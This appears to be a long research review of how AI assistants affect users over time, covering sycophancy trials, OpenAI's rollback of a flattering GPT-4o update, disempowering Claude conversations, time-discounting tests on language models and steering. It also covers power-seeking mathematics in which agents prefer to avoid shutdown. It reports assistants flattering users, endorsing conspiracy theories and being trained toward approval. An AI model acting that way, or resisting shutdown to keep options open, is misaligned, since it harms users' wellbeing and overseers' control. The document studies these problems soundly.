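A developer who asked for ratings at the end of these conversations would collect data that favoured sycophancy. But the experiments don't show how much damage the sycophancy did. They compared it with an assistant that disapproved, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chats nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone made up with a friend.

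### Days and weeks of use

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral assistant and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The suggested topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so uncritical support could do real harm.

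People with the sycophantic assistant reported less satisfaction with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication more than their primary outcomes do.

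People who used the sycophantic assistant didn't differ significantly from the other group in how much time they spent with others, how understood they felt by them, their intellectual humility or their emotional well-being. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because they compared their friends with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the assistant, while in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers didn't assign it at random, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

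They also let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that the assistant they chose gave the most useful advice. Perhaps they knowingly preferred a pleasant conversation to a useful one. They may also not have expected any later harm to their friendships. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because nobody told participants about any such harm.

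A bad answer does more harm if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the assistant's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, so discussing personal problems rather than hobbies raised the rate by only about 16 points.

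A language model also rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advice was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single score for the stakes. People reported following high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases, and the rate didn't clearly fall as the stakes rose. This is a little worrying for irreversible harm, since a careful person would want better evidence before doing something permanent. But the score mixes reversibility with the other two ratings, and the researchers didn't assign the stakes at random.

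The researchers detected no lasting benefit from following the advice. Talking about personal problems lowered well-being for a short time compared with talking about hobbies, but the two groups' long-term results did not differ. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have done better with a human adviser or with no advice at all.

The trial also had encouraging results. People whose assistant had access to their personal details followed its advice slightly more often and reported higher well-being than those whose assistant did not. Only 0.09% of the assistant's messages contained potentially harmful advice. A filter stopped those messages from reaching participants, so Luettgau and colleagues could not observe what happens when someone receives dangerous advice and follows it.

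Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied personalisation in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the assistant had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a questionnaire, and a third had neither.

Feelings of closeness to the assistant rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and people also found it more competent and useful with repeated use. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these trends. It also didn't lead people to accept more impossible suggestions from the assistant in a test of over-reliance, or to regret what they had shared.

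In two of the groups, people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice. Everyone in the trial used an assistant, so we can't tell whether the assistant caused this or something else did, such as answering the same questions a second time. The comparison between groups is more informative. People whose assistant used the questionnaire were 0.30 points more comfortable asking human experts than people with the unpersonalised assistant. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an assistant with a file on its user seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person.

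### Working without the assistant

Correct answers can also harm people later if they deprive them of practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which had the solutions, for all but the last three. On those three, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

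Much of that gap may come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the group with the assistant. Weak solvers could meet that cutoff with GPT-5's help and then fail problems once it was gone.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping (10% against 7%) was not. At least for fractions, the evidence that a few minutes of help lowers later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

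How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups scored similarly on the first test, but people chose their own way of using the assistant, and those who wanted quick answers may have cared less about the task. Their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved.

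*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a smaller trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers completed a learning task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to AI scored lowest.

An assistant can be designed to do less damage. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse when it was taken away. A version that guided students like a tutor partly prevented this. A rater who sees only one exchange may still prefer the version that gives the answer.

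Losing a skill isn't always worth preventing. Sharma and colleagues, who studied how assistants can pull people away from their own values, count it as disempowering only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is their example of a loss that isn't disempowering. Losing the ability to work with fractions might be disempowering for someone comparing loans, but these trials measured test scores a few minutes after the help ended, not later financial decisions.

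### A week of conversations with Claude

Harms that are too rare or too dangerous for a trial may still appear in records from deployed systems. Sharma and colleagues used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The ratings for each kind of distortion ranged from none to severe.

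Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk to someone seeking personal advice.

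The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users had cut off relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, while others had sent messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it. These counts probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. The classifier also makes mistakes, and it can't check whether users did what they said they did.

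Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values.

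This resembles the Princeton shopping trial, where customers were content until they learned what they had bought. However, part of the pattern results from how the classifier worked. It used expressions of regret as evidence that an action had gone against someone's values, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

The researchers raise another possible explanation for the high ratings, which is that some people may want to defer. Patients often let a doctor decide, and they may be just as glad of it a year later. If users feel the same about an assistant, a developer who trains it to hand every decision back to them would be overriding a stable preference. Telling this apart from short-sighted approval would require asking the same users again after they had lived with the results, but the records don't link a user's conversations.

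The records also don't show how users would have rated a different answer to the same message. People who ask an assistant about personal troubles may rate answers more generously than people who ask it to fix code. This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appeared within each subject area, but users may differ in other ways.

Even if users rate disempowering responses highly, an assistant need not become harmful if its developer trains it on something other than those ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering responses much, whereas raw thumbs-up data might have increased it.

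The share of rated conversations that were potentially disempowering rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new models, but it was gradual, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Most of the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team published its classification prompts so that other companies could count their own cases.

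### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had added thumbs-up data to the update's training. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

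A made-up example shows how this could happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points more than an honest one on user approval and 1 point less on everything else. If approval has weight w and everything else has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total when 2w > 1 − w, that is, when w is above one third. Raising the weight on approval from 30% to 35% would make training favour the flattering answer instead of the honest one. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

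The update scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it collected feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

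In the second post, OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try new models earlier and comment on them. It also said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when user tests looked good. The posts don't define long-term satisfaction or give a date by which anyone could check the promises.

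OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and restoring the old version reversed all of them together. The case therefore does not prove that thumbs-up data make a model sycophantic. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The case is much stronger evidence about testing, because the company had to withdraw a model that users had liked in a trial.

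The fault was also unusually easy to see and reverse, and became obvious after about two days of widespread use. If an update had slowly made people worse at resolving arguments with their families, it would probably have passed the same tests, and there might have been no public reaction to prompt a review.

### Short and long experiments in advertising

Companies usually test a change to a product with an A/B test, in which users are randomly given one of two versions. Advertising experiments show how much the early results can differ from the later ones. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google published *Focusing on the Long-Term*, a study of how people respond to advertisements next to search results. Showing more advertisements earns more money at first, but if the advertisements are poor, people learn to ignore them and click on fewer later ones.

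To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. The team used the results to predict long-run effects from early measurements. Google then halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. A company looking only at immediate revenue would have had no reason to do this.

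A later experiment, which Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov described in 2018, lasted 21 months and covered almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora. The researchers assigned listeners to nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements per hour. More advertisements led people to listen less, and the effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

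An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a radio service plays 10% more advertisements per hour, and people listen 4% less during a one-month test. Revenue rises by about 5.6%, since 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056. If listening eventually falls by 12% instead, revenue falls by about 3.2%.

These experiments show that a company can measure effects over many months and act on them. But Google and Pandora had a financial reason to do so, since annoyed users cost them money. The sycophantic assistants in the trials by Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues, by contrast, made people want to come back. A company that tested such an assistant for 21 months and measured only how much people used it might judge it an excellent product.

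### What longer or larger studies could reach

Trials with chatbots have mostly been too small to study severe harm. At the rate found in the Claude records, the 4,960 conversations in Google DeepMind's trial would include about four with severe potential to distort beliefs. Assuming conversations are independent, a trial would need about 31,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant doubles this rate. Such a trial would also raise an ethical problem, because the researchers would have to let the harmful conversations happen.

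Records contain enough of these conversations but don't show what caused them. Someone who becomes isolated may turn to an assistant, or an assistant may make someone isolated, and the transcripts would look similar. A company could combine trials and records by randomly assigning a small share of its users to a less sycophantic model and following both groups for a year. This would give a large sample and a fair comparison if users consented and the company measured something other than how much they used the product.

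Even this would miss effects that spread from one person to another. In the three-week trial, each participant's friends went on behaving much as before. If everyone in a town used a sycophantic assistant, people might become less willing to apologise to one another, and friendships could suffer more than the trial suggests, or people might notice the change and adapt. Researchers could test this by assigning whole towns to different assistants, but they would need many towns because each would count as a single observation.

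Products also change too quickly for a long trial to test a single version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch, so an experiment as long as Pandora's would have outlasted several versions of the assistant. Its results might still apply to later models, but only if the effect came from something those models shared, such as training on immediate approval.

None of these trials or records covers harm to people who are not yet born. The worst outcomes researchers observed fell on users or people they knew, and many could be repaired with an apology or more practice. To measure the harm if an assistant persuaded a town to drain its aquifer, a trial would have to compare that town with similar towns that received different advice, and wait a century for the result. Google's engineers could predict long-run clicks from early measurements because they had watched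 what users did months later, but nobody can test an early warning sign for the aquifer that way.

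## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers can also directly test how a finished model weighs the present against the future. Economists and psychologists have long measured this in people by offering them repeated choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Language models can take the same test in minutes, but their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

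### From choices to a curve

A widely used questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999, has 27 questions, such as whether you would prefer $31 today or $85 in a week. To interpret the answers, researchers usually assume hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward of r after a delay of t has a present value of

V = r/(1 + kt).

A larger k means more impatience. Someone is indifferent between the two sums if

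31 = 85/(1 + 7k),

which gives a k of about 0.25 per day. Anyone with a lower k should wait for the $85. Another question offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and only someone with a k below about 0.00016 should wait for that. A person who waits in the first case but not the second has a k somewhere in between, and the other questions narrow the range.

### What a hyperbolic curve implies

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices to find the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000 at 12 months, money a year away would count half as much as money today.

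Longer delays help distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. In this example, exponential discounting would halve the weight every year, so the model would choose a payment 60 months away only if it were at least $32,000, more than the test offered. With hyperbolic discounting, k would be 1/12 per month and $6,000 would be enough. GPT-4o's answers closely matched a hyperbola and fitted an exponential curve poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved as general capability rose, while the exponential fit worsened.

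The researchers excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve from the main analysis. The trend therefore describes models with fairly orderly time preferences and doesn't show that language models in general have them.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future because their discount curves are hyperbolic. A hyperbolic curve eventually stays above any exponential curve, but that may take a very long time if k is large. If k is 1 per year, as in the example above, money ten years away has 9% of its present weight, compared with 60% for a planner who discounts exponentially at 5% a year. The hyperbolic agent gives less weight than the exponential planner to every year until about year 88.

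In the aquifer example, the outcome depends heavily on k. With a k of 0.1 per year, the losses from draining the aquifer outweigh the gain by year 290. With a k of 1, this takes about 2.2 million years, so an agent that considered only the first million years would drain it.

People's choices also tend to fit a hyperbola, which economists usually treat as a sign of short-run impatience. A model trained on human writing may have learned to answer money questions the way people do.

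### Apparent patience

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's questionnaire to several models, reported values of k, and compared the results with those of the people in Kirby's comparison group. The table adds what each k would imply for later rewards.

| Who answered | k per day | Weight after 30 days | After 1 year | After 100 years |
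|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | 72% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 93% | 52% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 95% | 63% | 1.7% |

The models look several times more patient than people. But the questionnaire only covers delays from a week to about six months, so the last column is a large extrapolation. Even if the extrapolation held, an agent with a k of 0.0016 per day would need to look about 35,000 years ahead before the aquifer's losses outweighed the gain.

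A second method in the same study casts doubt on this apparent patience. The researchers varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where a model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k from those switches was 0.018. This is seven times the questionnaire's estimate for the same model and indicates more impatience than the human figure.

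When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to explain its reasoning before answering, they found a switching point on only 10 questions. The model still took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7 per day, over a thousand times the questionnaire's figure. When the later sum was $85, its explanation mentioned possible inflation, but prices would have to nearly triple within the week to justify that choice. In another case, the model took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched at $925, and gave almost the same explanation for both choices.

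Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked whether models trade delay against reward in an orderly way at all. They tested open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, with later payments of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They then fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r),

where d is the extra delay and r is the premium for waiting. Choosing between $11 today and $25 in a week, for instance, means considering a premium of 127%. If a model discounts the future, b_d should be negative and b_p positive, so that a longer wait requires a larger premium.

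Most of the models didn't follow this pattern. Qwen3-8B followed it most clearly, requiring a larger premium for longer delays. The premium Qwen3-4B required shrank as the delay grew, as though waiting were a benefit. Letting models reason before answering made them more consistent on general tests of rational choice, but several reasoning models still had no orderly time preference.

The questionnaire's low values of k may therefore be weak evidence of patience. A model that favoured the larger number and ignored the delay would usually choose to wait, and so get a low k. Qwen3-4B's answers agreed with its fitted k on 24 of the 27 questions, but a preference for large numbers could produce similar agreement.

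### Choosing before a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a stated deadline. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a date by which the result would count. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, so it was the only sensible choice.

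The table shows how often four of the models chose the larger sum.

| Model | No deadline | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 55% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 96% | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

When the deadline was one to five years away, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the study's main subject, nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first, which can make it seem undecided. When the researchers swapped the options, it chose the same one at most 6% of the time. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference. If a town relied on such a model to decide whether to drain or preserve an aquifer, the order of the options in the prompt could determine the outcome.

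Several of the most capable models tested, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, made the sensible choice 95–100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so by following a crude rule, choosing the smaller sum whenever the deadline was under ten years. But the larger sum always arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that checked the dates properly would also switch at ten years. The researchers point out that the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. Both sums arrive before those deadlines, so the deadline no longer determines the answer. Moving the larger payment to year seven in some prompts would test for the rule better.

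Following a deadline is different from giving weight to what happens after it. If a mayor asks for the best result within five years, and draining the aquifer would produce it, a model that follows the instruction will recommend draining it, even if the city runs short of water later.

The prompts without a deadline come closer to measuring patience, but they detect only steep discounting. Any planner whose discount rate is below about 16% a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. A planner with a rate of 5% would look patient on this test and still drain the aquifer. Some models also lacked a stable preference on these prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum every time when the prompt listed it second, but only 23% of the time when the prompt listed it first.

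### Changing the preference from inside

Developers could try to correct a model's time preference by intervening in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether an answer was oriented towards the short or the long term. They used the classifier to find a direction v in the space of activations. While the model was running, they then replaced the activations h at one layer with

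h + αv,

where a positive α pushes the model towards the long term and a negative α towards the short term.

At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise the probability of a long-term answer from 54% to about 80%. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, but the classifier was most accurate at layer 26, at 99%. A layer where researchers can easily detect a preference is therefore not necessarily a good place to change it.

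Steering also affected free-form advice. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote more about resilience and shared purpose if the researchers steered it towards the long term, and more about immediate communication and deadlines if they steered it towards the short term. Another language model scored these answers partly by counting words related to time, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings. The scores might therefore reflect a change in vocabulary more than a change in the model's recommendations. Stronger steering, at an α of 60, made the output incoherent.

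These results come from one small model. A developer who wanted to protect the aquifer this way would also need to show that steering improves the model's decisions, for instance by repeating the deadline questions. Steering towards the long term could easily make those answers worse, since the larger sum is the wrong choice when it arrives after the deadline.

### Money and lives

All three papers measure discounting with money, which is a poor substitute for welfare. Someone who can earn 5% a year on savings has good reason to prefer $1,000 now to $1,040 next year, even with no pure time preference. A model that gives the same answer may just be applying ordinary financial advice. The questions also concern payments to whoever is choosing, not harm to other people.

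Asking about lives instead of money would avoid the problem of interest rates, because a life saved today cannot earn interest. The method Mazeika and colleagues used to compare lives in different countries could be adapted for this. They asked a model to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people, fitted a utility curve for each country, and calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly.

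Researchers could replace the countries with dates and ask about lives saved now versus lives saved in year 100. They could then compare the result with the answers Cropper and colleagues got from American households. A similar test could compare an aquifer lost now with one lost later. Either test would have to vary the order and wording of the options, because these strongly affected the answers about money.

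### What the answers reveal about an objective

A fitted k summarises a model's answers to a set of questions. It isn't the discount factor γ in the training algorithm, and it doesn't measure the raters' feedback horizon.

Training on immediate approval may even produce patient answers. If a user asks whether to spend or save a bonus, a rater comparing two replies may well prefer the one that recommends saving, because it sounds responsible. The model then learns to recommend patience, although its reward depends entirely on how the reply looked to a rater who judged it within a minute. The same training could also teach the model to reassure a town that its aquifer will refill, if raters like that answer when they read it.

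The choices are also hypothetical, and models sometimes treat them that way. In one transcript published by Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between $20 and $30 reasoned that it couldn't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then picked the $30. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B similarly wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose the later payment. An answer that can contradict the reasoning just before it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a longer task.

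The answers also depend on the role the prompt assigns. Telling the two Qwen3 models to answer as a heroin patient raised their questionnaire values of k by about 60%. Yet when Qwen3-8B played the same role and explained its reasoning, it chose to wait 117 days rather than take $54 immediately, saying that waiting might help with impulse control. A developer cannot infer from either result how the model behaves in the role of a helpful assistant.

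Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to open-ended questions. They asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, and compared the replies with the preferences measured from paired choices. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the preferences aren't just a product of the two-option format, but the models were still only stating choices that had no consequences.

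A more direct test would be to give an agent control of a reservoir in a hundred-year simulation and measure how much water it left. The instructions must not hint that conservation is the right answer, or the agent might conserve water only because it recognised the test's purpose.

Researchers could also check whether the money test detects the effects of a short feedback horizon by giving it to the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained, some on immediate feedback and others on hindsight feedback. If both kinds of assistant gave the same answers about $1,000 now and $2,000 next year, the test would have missed the fault that mattered to the customers.

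## Benefits and dangers of longer-horizon objectives

Some researchers want AI objectives to give more weight to long-term consequences, while others warn that a system that plans far ahead is harder to control. These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem because training involves two horizons: how far ahead the evaluator looks when judging an action, and how far ahead the system plans in order to earn good judgements.

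### The argument about alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for training assistants on what people like in the moment while neglecting how repeated use affects those people. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, compare the early benefits and later harms of AI in four areas of well-being.

In cognition, an assistant saves effort today but may weaken people's skills. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. In social life, an assistant offers advice and company, but people who get used to a companion with no needs of its own may lose patience with their friends. Emotionally, its constant availability can calm an anxious person but also make them dependent on it. In identity and agency, a teenager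 can explore an identity with a chatbot without fear of judgement, but someone who always consults it instead of reflecting may stop trusting their own intuition.

Even a user who looked back years later might not notice some of these harms. For example, people who get answers on demand may contribute less to shared knowledge. Researchers have only speculated about this effect, but if it is real, no single conversation adds noticeably to it, and asking users about their own experiences would not reveal it.

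Denton and colleagues synthesise existing studies and report no new experiments. They acknowledge that training is only one cause of these harms. Some of the long-term effects they describe are good. For example, AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. An objective that penalised companionship in general would therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

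One proposal is to collect evidence about users over days, months and years, and turn it into training objectives, evaluations and limits on training data. Immediate usefulness would still count. Such evidence is difficult to use in training because it describes what happened to a person over a long time, while training requires a score for each response.

Suppose one style of reply lowers users' well-being a year later by 0.01 standard deviations. A developer who randomly assigned users to that style or a different one would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run this experiment, but it would measure only the combined effect of a year of such replies and couldn't show which reply caused the harm.

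Whether users come back is a long-term measure that companies can already collect cheaply and easily, but Denton and colleagues warn against using it. Recommender systems once maximised clicks, and when their developers moved to "long-term value", they mostly measured it by retention and continued engagement. If one assistant helps a user settle a quarrel in a single conversation, and another soothes the user every evening for a month while the quarrel continues, the second would score higher on retention, with thirty visits to one. Using retention would therefore make the objective worse, even though it has a longer horizon than a thumbs-up.

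### Asking again after people have acted

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice. When someone discusses one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, BITE asks for a first rating. It then monitors the person's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. If one arrives, BITE shows the original conversation again and asks whether the person would now rate it differently.

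Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

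Most changes were unfavourable to the chatbot, but the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. All 29 changes in clarity went the same way, so if they were independent, the p-value would be far below 0.068. The researchers probably compared averages for each person, in which case only a few people account for the changes. They also tested five qualities, so one p-value just under 0.05 isn't surprising.

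The interviews help explain why opinions changed. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and found the instructions confusing and the meal disappointing, although BITE hadn't collected ratings of that conversation. Both participants learned something they couldn't have known when they first read the answer.

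BITE finds only some of the relevant consequences. It matches an email with a conversation only if the words they share make up more than half of the distinct words in the two combined. A confirmation email with 100 distinct words can't match a conversation with 300, because even a complete overlap gives only a third. BITE also misses consequences that never produce an email or that take longer than two weeks.

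Privacy is another obstacle, since BITE needs data on what people do after they close the chatbot. It keeps browsing records on the user's device and asks permission to share only those from between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. People may be less willing to share what followed a conversation about debt or divorce, and those are the conversations where a later rating would be most informative.

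The cost seems manageable. Participants received between $40 and $100 each, so each of the 71 pairs of ratings cost roughly $4.50 to $11 in payments. At that price, 50,000 pairs would cost between $225,000 and $560,000. But each pair contains two ratings of the same answer, so it doesn't show which of two answers is better.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't train a model on the ratings or claim that the second rating is the correct one. Someone may mark down sensible advice because bad luck led to a poor outcome, or remember doubts they never had. A later rating is most useful when the person can say what they learned between the two ratings.

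### Written principles and what models do

Developers can also write down what a model should do about late and irreversible effects, without waiting for anyone to experience them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests, and to avoid fostering reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how severe and reversible it is and how many people it affects. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially cautious before taking destructive actions during autonomous work, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay.

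OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, has similar provisions. Under these provisions, models should not flatter users or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. When models act on a user's behalf, they should limit side effects and check with the user before taking steps that are costly or hard to undo.

These rules would help with the aquifer if the assistant recognised that draining it was permanent. But neither document specifies how to weigh a gain today against a loss in year 100, so the model still has to decide how much the later residents matter. Denton and colleagues add that training on written principles still mostly involves judging isolated outputs. A rule against encouraging dependence, for example, is hard to apply to a single friendly reply.

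A written principle is also no evidence that a model follows it. The Model Spec already warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues' records of Claude date from December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether Claude follows it. A fair test would score what the model does when the answer people like best differs from the one that serves them best. Asking the model whether it cares about users' long-term interests would mostly test whether it had learned the text.

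### How patience makes power useful

The case for short horizons starts from the observation that resources and freedom of action help with almost any long-term goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as the average reward per step that an agent could go on to earn from there, taken over many possible goals:

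POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest discounted return available from s under a given reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which is permanent, or enter a lobby. From the lobby it can stay put or move to any of eight rooms, where it then remains. Each of these ten states has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent knows the rewards in advance and collects a state's reward at every step it spends there. The average reward for shutdown is 0.5, so its power is 0.5. In the lobby the agent can pick the best of nine rewards, which averages 0.9, so the lobby's power is 0.9 for every discount factor γ.

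How often the agent prefers the lobby does depend on γ. Per step, shutdown is worth r_off, and the lobby is worth

(1−γ) · r_lobby + γ · m,

where m is the highest of the nine rewards. Since r_off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the lobby wins equals the average of this expression, which is 0.5(1−γ) + 0.9γ = 0.5 + 0.4γ.

If a one-way corridor of 100 states, each with its own random reward, leads into the lobby, the agent has to pass through all of them before it has any choice, and the chance becomes 0.5 + 0.4γ^101.

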